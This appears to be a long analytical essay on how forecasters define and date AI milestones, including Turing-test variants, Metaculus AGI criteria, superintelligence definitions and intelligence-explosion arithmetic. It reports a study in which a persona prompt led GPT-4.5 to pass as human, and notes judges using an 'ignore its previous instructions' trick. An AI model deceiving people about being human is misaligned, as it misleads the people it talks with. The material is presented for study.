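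Suppose a forecaster gives the AI interpreter a 30% chance of being feasible by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2035. She also sees a 10% chance that it will be deployed less than five years after it becomes feasible, and a 25% chance that deployment will take more than 15 years. To be consistent, she must give deployment at most a 40% chance by 2035 and at least a 35% chance by 2050.

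## Turing tests and human-level AI

A machine passes a Turing test if people who converse with it cannot reliably tell that it is a machine. Some forecasters define advanced AI as AI that can pass such a test. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, the answer to the question *AGI When?* is the year in which an AI can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test", so passing that test counts as AGI by definition. If human-level AI instead means AI that can do every job as well as people, connecting it to a Turing test requires an argument, and the strength of that argument depends on the version of the test.

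### The imitation game and its settings

Alan Turing described the test in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and called it the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. Shieber (2004) compares the test to checking whether something is a meter long by holding it against an object of that length. The test works only if the judge compares the relevant properties, and a short chat may reveal few of them.

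Turing left many details of his test unspecified. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) points out that in places he has both a man and the machine pretend to be a woman. He mentioned five minutes of questioning when he predicted that, by about 2000, an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification in that time.

Others have since written more detailed rules for the Turing test. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by the end of 2029, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out their rules. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ended in 2019, offered a silver medal for passing a text-only test, but no program ever won the medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the test's format. Metaculus uses a two-hour adversarial test as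 one part of its definition of "general AI".

| Setting | Turing's prediction | Loebner silver medal | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Metaculus "general AI" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 minutes | 25 minutes for one human and one machine | 2 hours with each candidate | 2 hours |
| Judges | Average people | Four experts | Three people whom a committee selects | Not specified |
| Do judges try to expose the machine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with difficult questions that favor the humans |
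| Media | Text | Text | Text | Text, images and audio |
| Pass mark | Judges right at most 70% of the time | Fool half of the judges | Fool two of three judges, and rank at least level with two of three humans | Not specified |

A Turing test is more demanding if it is longer and its judges are more skilled, as long as the pass mark stays the same. But passing a two-hour test does not strictly require being able to pass a five-minute one, because a machine might seem odd at first and later convince the judges that it is human. It does require this if extra conversation never makes judges worse at spotting the machine.

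Whether a chatbot passes a Turing test can depend on the pass mark. In 2014, the organizers of one contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed after it fooled a third of the judges, just above the 30% that Turing's prediction implies. Kurzweil rejected the claim and thought the chatbot's conversation was about typical for its time.

Luck also affects whether a machine passes. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that each judge can only guess. Its chance of fooling at least two of four judges is 11/16, or 69%, so it would miss the silver medal almost a third of the time. A weak machine can also pass if it is tested repeatedly. If it has a 20% chance of passing each session, its chance of passing at least once in three sessions is 49%.

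A computer can meet either of the two conditions in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet without meeting the other. If the judges think all four candidates are human but rank the computer as the least human, it meets only the first condition. If each judge thinks only one candidate is human and ranks the computer as the second most human, it meets only the second.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes an even more adversarial version, in which all the human participants try to stop the AI from passing. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the people it competes with. In 2025 the median forecast was May 2029, while Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that a machine would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test by the end of 2029. An AI could pass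 either test without passing the other, because the long, informed, adversarial test has better-informed judges and the Kurzweil–Kapor test has a higher pass mark.

### Passing without human-level AI

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic argument that passing does not require intelligence. In his thought experiment, programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and a machine stores them all. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass an hour-long test only by looking up replies, and the intelligence in those replies would be the programmers'.

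Nobody could build Block's machine, because if a judge can choose among a million sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table needs 10^120 conversations. The machine still works as a counterexample because it is coherent, which is all that a counterexample to an entailment has to be.

Block's lookup-table objection to the Turing test matters less for the milestones that forecasters date, because these concern what machines can do, not how they do it. A lookup table that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would satisfy the definition of HLMI. Block's table doesn't satisfy it because the table can only chat, and only has replies for the first hour of conversation.

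Jones and Bergen provide a real counterexample. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge chatted with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which was human. The 1,023 games in the analysis had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen gave some of the AI models a "persona" prompt, instructing them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human.

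| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga* reports that *PNAS* published the study on May 19, 2026. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

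Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%. This criterion makes passing easier in small experiments, where even a real difference may not be significant. Among the Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%), which is not significantly below half, but the same rate over 760 games would be. This problem doesn't affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which scored significantly above 50% in both groups of participants.

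GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test but could not do every job. For example, it could not clean a room or reliably finish software projects that take a person days. Passing a five-minute Turing test therefore does not require human-level AI.

The judges' questions help explain this. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they said something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. Better judges would presumably have identified the AI more often.

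### What a better interrogation could establish

Turing wanted the questions to cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as Jones and Bergen quote him. A skilled judge with unlimited time could teach the machine an unfamiliar game and then play it, ask for a legal argument, or send a program with a subtle bug. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* stresses that this is much harder than a fixed list of questions, because judges can concentrate on any weakness they find. If a job consists of reading and writing, the judge can even ask the machine to do that job during the test.

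To pass a Turing test, a machine only has to do as well as the person in the other chat window. Most people asked about an obscure tax rule would say they don't know, so a machine can give the same answer and pass. To test for expert ability in every occupation, the organizers would need to compare the machine with a tax lawyer on tax, a surgeon on surgery, and so on through hundreds of jobs.

A Turing test would still not measure a machine's running cost or its ability to do physical work. A computer that costs a million dollars an hour can win Kurzweil his bet, and a machine might describe perfectly how to lift a patient out of bed without being able to do it.

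A two-hour conversation also reveals little about whether a machine can complete long projects. Suppose a machine loses track of what it is doing at random, on average once every 100 hours. It has a 98% chance of getting through the conversation without a lapse, but less than a 0.01% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour project without one. It could still finish the project if it could recover from its lapses, but the conversation would rarely show whether it can.

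Even the strictest test in the table therefore requires human-level AI only if we also assume that conversational ability carries over to long tasks and physical work, that the machine can reach expert level in every field, and, if the definition of human-level AI has a cost clause, that the machine is cheap enough.

### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Early in 2026, researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science argued in *Nature* that current AI has human-level general intelligence. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports that they cite GPT-4.5's 73% Turing test result but do not rely on conversation alone. They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, includes ordinary conversation and school exams. The expert level includes gold-medal results in mathematics competitions and doctoral exam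 problems, and the superhuman level includes revolutionary discoveries. The researchers think today's models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because no individual human reaches it.

EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* reports that the scientists who say AI has reached human level do not think this requires perfection, mastery of every task, or a biological resemblance to people. Even Einstein was not an expert in every field. They also reject the objection that AI has no body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

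Their conclusion could be correct even if HLMI is decades away. They compare AI with a single person, who cannot do every job, whereas HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "human-level" should mean.

A critic can also object that conversation may be weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Someone who can talk sensibly for an hour about running a restaurant can probably do much of the work, because these abilities usually develop together in people, but they may not in AI. The researchers reply that they judge AI by the same kind of evidence that people use to judge each other's intelligence. That reply is more convincing for new proofs and working programs than for small talk, with which ELIZA fooled nearly a quarter of the judges. Ng (2026) also thinks that the traditional Turing test cannot reliably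 detect AGI, and proposes a different one in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*.

Both news reports mention a March 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is weak evidence against the *Nature* article, because the question was about one method of reaching AGI, the respondents may have used a stricter definition of AGI, and AI has improved greatly since then.

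### Human-level AI that fails the test

Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that an intelligent machine could fail the test because it has not lived a human life. People pick up many associations that nobody teaches them. A judge could ask how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how good a pile of dry leaves would be as a hiding place, and compare the answers with those of ordinary people surveyed beforehand. The comparison would expose a machine that had no human body or childhood, however well it reasoned.

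French compared the Turing test to a test of flight on an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders count something as flying only if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on radar, so a helicopter fails the test.

The argument looked stronger before language models, which learn from vast amounts of text by people who have lived human lives. The undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's study could ask about campus life and the latest slang, yet they still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) came closer to French's questions by including word association among its six tasks. Its 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems showed that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing, though it has not necessarily closed.

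French's conclusion requires only that a machine could do every job and still give odd answers about cereal names. Some jobs, such as advertising, require knowing how people react to words, but a machine could predict those reactions without reacting in typical ways itself. Humans can fail Turing tests too. The people who competed with GPT-4.5 convinced the judge in only 27% of games, but this does not mean they lack human-level intelligence.

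### Ability and willingness to imitate

A capable machine may also fail a Turing test because it does not imitate a human, or does so in the wrong way. The creator of the chatbot Mitsuku, which won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, observed that a chatbot seems less human if it gives the exact population of Norway, while answering "no idea" seems more human but is useless. In Jones and Bergen's study, a lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable clues that a witness was human.

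The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model. Both this prompt and the shorter one told the model to convince the judge that it was human, so the persona gave it a better way to do so rather than more willingness to try. Jones and Bergen see no important difference between crediting the model and crediting the people who wrote the prompt, since developers could train the model to behave this way by default.

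Public chatbots usually admit to being AI and refuse certain requests, so a judge can often identify one by asking for something it won't do. Failing in this way is weak evidence of whether a lab could build a version that passes, which is what matters for HLMI because HLMI is about feasibility.

A comment on *On the Loebner Silver Prize* suggests that a system able to automate AI research could soon produce one able to win the silver medal. This is a causal bridging assumption, like the assumption that AI would design the robots it needs for physical work. The first system wouldn't need to seem human itself.

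### Is imitating a human one of "every task"?

If "every task" includes persuading a judge that one is human, HLMI requires the ability to pass a Turing test. One reason to include it is that some jobs require something similar. An undercover police officer, for example, may spend hours online pretending to be a teenager. A machine that did this better than the officer would have to be very good at passing for human.

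The exemption clause does not cover the Turing test if an "intrinsic" advantage is one that remains however well a machine performs. Being human sounds like an obvious intrinsic advantage in a contest over who seems human, which is a reason to exempt the test. But the judge sees only the messages, so a human has no advantage over a machine that sends equally convincing ones. Jury service is different because a juror must be human no matter how well a machine does the work.

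Turing's variant in which a man and a machine both pretend to be women supports the same view, because the man cannot win just by being himself.

The definition of HLMI does not settle whether imitating a human counts as a task, so a forecaster should decide this before comparing dates. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to HLMI by 2045, but only 30% to a machine that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test by then. If she counts imitation as a task, these probabilities are inconsistent. If she doesn't, they are consistent as long as she gives at least a 20% chance to HLMI arriving by 2045 without a machine that can pass the test.

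Definitions limited to occupations are less open to this dispute, because hardly any job consists of proving that one is human. An undercover officer's job is an exception, and full automation of labor would include it unless the exemption excludes the relevant part of the job.

### Experts who disagreed about the order

In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and exceed the human level. The attendees agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones but disagreed on the order of those three.

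One person expected the Nobel milestone to be easier than the Turing test because a machine must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass the Turing test. Another thought both would require the same kinds of intelligence, but that a machine would also have to fake human irrationality and emotions to pass the Turing test. Someone else thought the third-grade milestone might come first because better language processing could be enough to pass the exam, even if the machine was not as intelligent as a child.

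None of these experts made a logical mistake, because a machine can do great science without seeming human, and it may chat well for five minutes without being able to do any science. The closest thing to an entailment is from the Turing test to the third-grade test, because a judge can ask third-grade questions. But the judge might not ask them, or the machine might pose as someone who did badly at school.

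The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that some participants asked which version of the test the question meant. The researchers encouraged them to think of an hour-long test, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. It is unclear how many experts had the hour-long test in mind when they answered. The 2025 result came 15 years before the median date if they meant a five-minute test, but it does not settle the forecast if they meant an hour-long one.

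### "Weakly general" and "general" AI on Metaculus

In two popular Metaculus questions, forecasters predict when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. In 2026, the median dates were September 2027 for weakly general AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and November 2030 for general AI, with about 1,900. Despite the names, a system could meet the definition of "general" without meeting the definition of "weakly general."

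Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the "weakly general" question. Metaculus has since removed that question's limit on the number of SAT exams in the training data. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the "general" question as it stood in March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes the full text of that question's programming requirement.

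| Part | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a test like the one for the Loebner silver medal | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Scores at least 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, known as Winograd schemas | Averages at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
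| Game or physical task | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car from instructions |
| Integration | One unified system | One unified system |

The conversation requirements come closest to a case where meeting one means meeting the other. The "general" question's two-hour test with images and audio is harder than 25 minutes of text, but it sets no pass mark and accepts a single demonstration. Passing the longer test implies being able to pass the shorter one only if the longer test's judges and pass mark are at least as strict.

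A system that meets the "general" definition would probably also do well on the Winograd sentences and the SAT. Judges could include both in a two-hour conversation, and a system that solves difficult programming problems is unlikely to struggle with school mathematics. These assumptions are reasonable, but the definition doesn't entail them.

The Atari game is a clearer example of why meeting the "general" AI definition doesn't guarantee meeting the "weakly general" one. If a system met every requirement for general AI but needed 500 hours of play to explore all 24 rooms, and no other system did better, general AI would have arrived before weakly general AI. Weakly general AI could also arrive first, because a system that meets all its requirements may be unable to assemble a model car.

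A forecaster can therefore predict that general AI will arrive before weakly general AI without contradicting herself, but she needs a reason. If she gives general AI a 50% chance by 2030 and weakly general AI only 40%, she must give at least a 10% chance to general AI existing by then without weakly general AI. That seems high, because she could easily check whether the stronger system can learn one old video game.

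The "general" question has become easier to satisfy. An old version, preserved in Manifold's copy, required at least 75% in every field as well as an average of 90%. A system that scored 92% in 49 of 50 fields and zero in the other would meet the current requirement but not the old one. Forecast dates for the old wording should therefore be the same as or later than those for the current wording.

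Whether weakly general AI is close depends partly on which Turing test one accepts. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick considered every requirement met except the Atari game, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. But GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test with ordinary people as judges, whereas Metaculus administrators have interpreted the silver-medal standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The definition also requires a single system to meet all four requirements, so successes by three different models do not satisfy it.

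## Superintelligence and human-level AI

Under some common definitions, superintelligence could arrive before human-level AI, even though superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance. The order depends on which tasks the AI must excel at, which people it must beat, and what it may cost. The AGI-09 attendees, however, agreed that superhuman AI would not come before their other milestones.

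### Definitions of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in a 2014 book. Müller and Bostrom quote it in their survey paper, but their survey question was worded differently. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording of the question that researchers answered in the organization's surveys. The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues uses the term "artificial superintelligence" for its top level, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the definition of that level.

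*Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. According to a signatory's article in Asia Times, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the statement on October 22, 2025. The demand does not define superintelligence, but an accompanying paragraph describes what AI companies want to build.

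The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has its own definition, as does *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The table gives the key words of each definition, with the AI Futures Project's paraphrased.

| Definition | Range | Margin | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "virtually all domains of interest" | "greatly exceeds" | "the cognitive performance of humans" |
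| Müller and Bostrom's survey | "most professions" | "greatly surpasses" | "every human" |
| AI Impacts | "all professions" | "vastly better", meaning "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper" | "humans" |
| Top level of "Levels of AGI" | "wide range of non-physical tasks" | "outperforms" | "100% of humans" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "significantly outperform" | "all humans" |
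| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Much better | The best humans |
| Genewein and colleagues | "a very broad spectrum of tasks" | "exceeds" | "human collectives", such as large organizations |

Bostrom and AI Impacts do not say which humans they compare AI with. Most of the other definitions compare it with the best person at each task, and none of the definitions clearly compares it with a typical person.

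The phrase "every human in most professions" can mean two things. Suppose there are 100 professions and everyone is trained in one. On the natural reading, the AI must greatly surpass the best specialists in most of the 100. On the other reading, the AI must greatly surpass each person in most professions, but which professions can differ from person to person. This is much easier because each person is a beginner in 99 of them. An AI as good as an ordinary professional in every field would meet this standard, so superintelligence in this sense would be little more than human-level AI.

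Genewein and colleagues set the highest standard. A company of a thousand engineers can design a processor that none of them could design alone, so an AI slightly better than the best engineer would outperform every individual but not the company. A thousand copies of that AI working together might outperform the company, but most of the definitions do not say whether copies count.

In "Levels of AGI", as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains, an AI is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman", the top level, if it outperforms everyone. For a fixed set of tasks, each level entails the ones below it. An AI that only just beats the best person at each task would qualify as "Superhuman".

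A "wide range" of tasks can also leave some out. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the framework for treating every system as either narrow or general. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an AI has mastered.

### When exceeding people requires matching them

An AI that far exceeds people at a task can also match them at it. A definition of superintelligence therefore entails a definition of human-level AI if it covers at least the same tasks, uses at least as high a human standard, has at least as strict a cost limit, and treats physical work the same way.

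Some pairs of definitions meet these conditions. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) takes the common view of AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks and describes superintelligence as going far beyond that. Müller and Bostrom define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, and superintelligence as one that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. A machine that meets the second definition also meets the first, and neither has a cost limit.

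The argument fails when the definition of human-level AI includes costs or physical work and the definition of superintelligence does not. Suppose an AI significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and so fits the description in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It has no body, it costs $50,000 an hour to run, and no other machine can do physical work as well as people. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, has not arrived, because machines cannot change a hospital bed better than a nurse, and the AI costs far more than a bookkeeper even though it keeps accounts better.

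Amodei, who heads Anthropic, might be forecasting something similar. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person working online can. This leaves out direct physical work, although the AI could give instructions to people and direct experiments.

The cost gap might close fairly quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends in hardware and algorithms continue. At that rate, the cost of the AI in the example would fall from $50,000 to $30 an hour in a little over five years. They warn that more advanced AI may need much more computing, but that would not make the existing system more expensive to run. The physical gap would remain unless someone developed capable robots, perhaps with the AI's help.

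Definitions of superintelligence can include these requirements too. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires an AI to beat groups of experts under price limits and to score near the maximum on physical ability. The costly AI without a body would not meet this definition. However, the AI's lead over the experts only has to be statistically significant, and even a tiny lead is significant if there are enough test tasks. If the lead varies by about 10 points from task to task, it needs to average 2 points to be significant on 100 tasks but only 0.2 points on 10,000.

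### "More capable or cheaper"

AI Impacts' definition of superintelligence requires machines to be either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than people, while its definition of HLMI requires them to be both better and cheaper. Machines that do every job vastly better than people but at ten times the cost would therefore be superintelligent without meeting the definition of HLMI.

Because of the word "or", superintelligence could also arrive without any improvement in ability. Suppose HLMI has just arrived, and machines do each job slightly better than people at nearly the same cost. If the cost then falls fourfold a year, the machines will be more than 100 times cheaper after four years and could count as vastly cheaper. But this trend applies to computing, and a robot nurse also needs motors, repairs and electricity, which may not get cheaper as quickly.

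The definition would be hard to satisfy without the option of being vastly cheaper, because some work leaves little room for improvement. An AI can't be vastly more accurate than a cashier who gives the right change 99.9% of the time. The words "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition also allow for such cases.

### How much "every task better" requires

HLMI is often called human-level AI, but no human is the best at every task. The best surgeon in the world, for example, is probably a mediocre tax lawyer. A machine as good as the best specialist in every field would therefore already be far more capable than any one person.

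*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes full AGI as able to do everything intellectual that the most capable people do. It compares such a system to one tireless worker who has all their abilities, speaks 100 languages and costs less than the minimum wage. It suggests that superintelligence would mean, at a bare minimum, many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert and work 100 times as fast, finishing a year's work in less than four days.

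HLMI comes close to requiring superintelligence as "Levels of AGI" defines it. If machines can do every task better than human workers, including the best ones, they outperform everyone at non-physical tasks. Three differences remain:

- "Human workers" may mean typical workers, in which case HLMI would not require machines to beat the best.
- HLMI may consist of many specialized machines, whereas the "Superhuman" level describes a single system. A program that passes each task to the right machine might be enough to turn them into one system.
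- HLMI has an exemption clause, and "Levels of AGI" does not.

Someone who thinks none of these differences matters should date the "Superhuman" level no later than HLMI, even though the names suggest the opposite order. On that view, the 2042 date that Portfolio reports for HLMI is also the latest possible date for this kind of superintelligence.

HLMI does not require superintelligence as defined in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The HLMI definition requires machines to be "better" than humans, which may mean only slightly better, while the statement requires them to be "significantly" better.

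### Uneven abilities

Even if superintelligence requires human-level AI, the two could arrive almost together, because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. The chess program Stockfish can beat every grandmaster but can do nothing else. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes more general systems as "spikey" because they outperform the smartest people in some intellectual competitions but still have serious weaknesses. Muehlhauser therefore expects AI to be far past human level at many jobs by the time it reaches that level at the last one.

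The table shows how this might work for an imaginary AI. A score of 100 means the AI equals the best human, and each score rises by 10 points a year.

| Skill | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Programming | 140 | 190 | 240 |
| Law | 110 | 160 | 210 |
| Teaching | 80 | 130 | 180 |
| Nursing | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The AI matches the best humans at every skill in 2040, when its nursing score reaches 100. If a score of 150 counts as greatly exceeding people, the AI greatly exceeds them at three of the five skills by 2039, when its law score reaches 150. It therefore meets the definition "greatly exceeds people at most skills" a year before it meets "matches people at every skill". It doesn't meet "greatly exceeds people at every skill" until 2045.

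Muehlhauser's argument is thus convincing for definitions of superintelligence that use "most", but much less so for those that use "all". Under an "all" definition, the delay depends on how fast the slowest skill improves. If the nursing score rose by only 2 points a year from 2035, it would reach 100 in 2060 and 150 in 2085. The AI would still greatly exceed people at most skills in 2039, but it would take 25 years to go from matching them at every skill to greatly exceeding them at every skill.

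Muehlhauser made an exception for when the abilities AI needs to improve itself come last, presumably because an AI that is good at AI research can speed up its progress in everything else. In the table, such an AI might raise its nursing score by much more than 10 points a year. If AI research is the last skill to reach human level, the other skills have to reach it without this help, though Muehlhauser notes that progress could still be fast afterwards.

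### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of milestones that begins with AI research and later reaches superintelligence. Roughly, an automated coder can do all the programming at an AI company, and a superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's research better than its best people. Readers can easily confuse what these milestones require with what they are supposed to cause.

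| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher requires an automated coder | Definition, if AI research includes programming |
| Superintelligence requires a superhuman AI researcher | Definition, if AI research is not one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows |
| An automated coder leads to a superhuman AI researcher | Causal claim that automated programming speeds up AI research |
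| A superhuman AI researcher leads to superintelligence | Causal claim that AI research by AI produces much better AI |

The two requirements also depend on matching cost limits, since a superintelligence might cost too much to replace a company's programmers. If the limits match, a consistent forecaster must date the automated coder no later than the superhuman AI researcher, and the superhuman AI researcher no later than superintelligence. The definitions do not determine how far apart the dates are or whether the later milestones will ever arrive. For example, a forecaster can consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and no superintelligence this century.

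The first causal claim depends on how much programming slows research down. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project, and choosing ideas and running experiments take the rest. Even if the automated coder works instantly, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so research becomes at most 1.7 times as fast. That speedup may bring the superhuman AI researcher forward by years, but it does not guarantee that one will ever exist.

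The second causal claim is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a better one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces it to early theoretical work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The speed of such an explosion would depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose superintelligence requires about a 1,000-fold improvement on some measure, or ten doublings, and the first doubling takes two years.

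| Length of each later doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 4 years |
| As long as the one before | 20 years |
| 50% longer than the one before | 227 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings are mathematically possible in four years. Genewein and colleagues think that such accelerating growth is possible in principle, but that obstacles usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite. They consider it unknown when obstacles would slow AI research. They also describe three other paths from AGI to superintelligence: training larger versions of the AGI, inventing new kinds of AI, and having many AIs work together. Superintelligence could therefore arrive without an intelligence explosion.

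*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* includes sustained self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence, so an AI that vastly outperformed everyone but could not improve itself would not qualify. Under this definition, superintelligence requires self-improvement, but that is not evidence that self-improvement leads to superintelligence.

AI researchers disagree about the causal claim. AI Impacts asked them about an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2022, 33% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 46% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely, and 21% gave it about an even chance. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer in 2023 was again an even chance.

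### The wait after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then asked how likely it is that superintelligence will exist within two years and within 30 years "thereafter". The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
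| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure reached 75% largely because 42% of the responses came from people at the conferences on general intelligence, who were much more confident than the others. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general AI. The mean for all respondents was 62%.

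The AI Impacts medians are 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years, similar to those of the other three groups. The 30-year median was 50% in 2016.

The two surveys asked about different intervals between HLMI and superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI starts at the level of a typical human, so it has to improve a great deal to surpass the best people in most professions. AI Impacts' HLMI starts above human workers, but it has to become vastly better or cheaper in all professions.

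Neither survey can show whether respondents expect HLMI to come first, because the questions ask about time from the arrival of HLMI. A respondent who expects superintelligence ten years before HLMI would give 100% for both periods if she answered literally, because superintelligence would already exist when HLMI arrived. Someone who expects superintelligence one year after HLMI would give the same answers.

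The answers are also hard to reconcile with the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL). Suppose a person holds two of the median views from 2023, a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50. Suppose she also gives a 60% chance that machines will be vastly better at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, even if HLMI comes early. She must then give at least an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that machines will be vastly better at all professions within 50 years, which is higher than the 10% chance she gives FAOL by then.

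Her answers could be consistent if she gives at least an 8% chance that the machines will be vastly better in AI Impacts' sense but will not meet the definition of FAOL, for example because they are too expensive. They could also be consistent if she thinks a major disruption to science is at least 44% likely, since the HLMI forecast assumes there won't be one. More likely, respondents did not compare the milestones.

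A 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews, conducted between October 1 and 9, asked 103 AI researchers about human-level AI and superintelligence separately, without assuming that one comes first. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. It defined superintelligence as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already exists and 5.9% thought superintelligence does.

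With these definitions, superintelligence requires AGI if the two ranges are the same and the superintelligence can also handle tasks outside its training. Superintelligence would then also need any breakthrough that AGI needs, so at least as many researchers should say that superintelligence needs one. Their answers are consistent with this. Over half thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives a figure of 69.6% for superintelligence.

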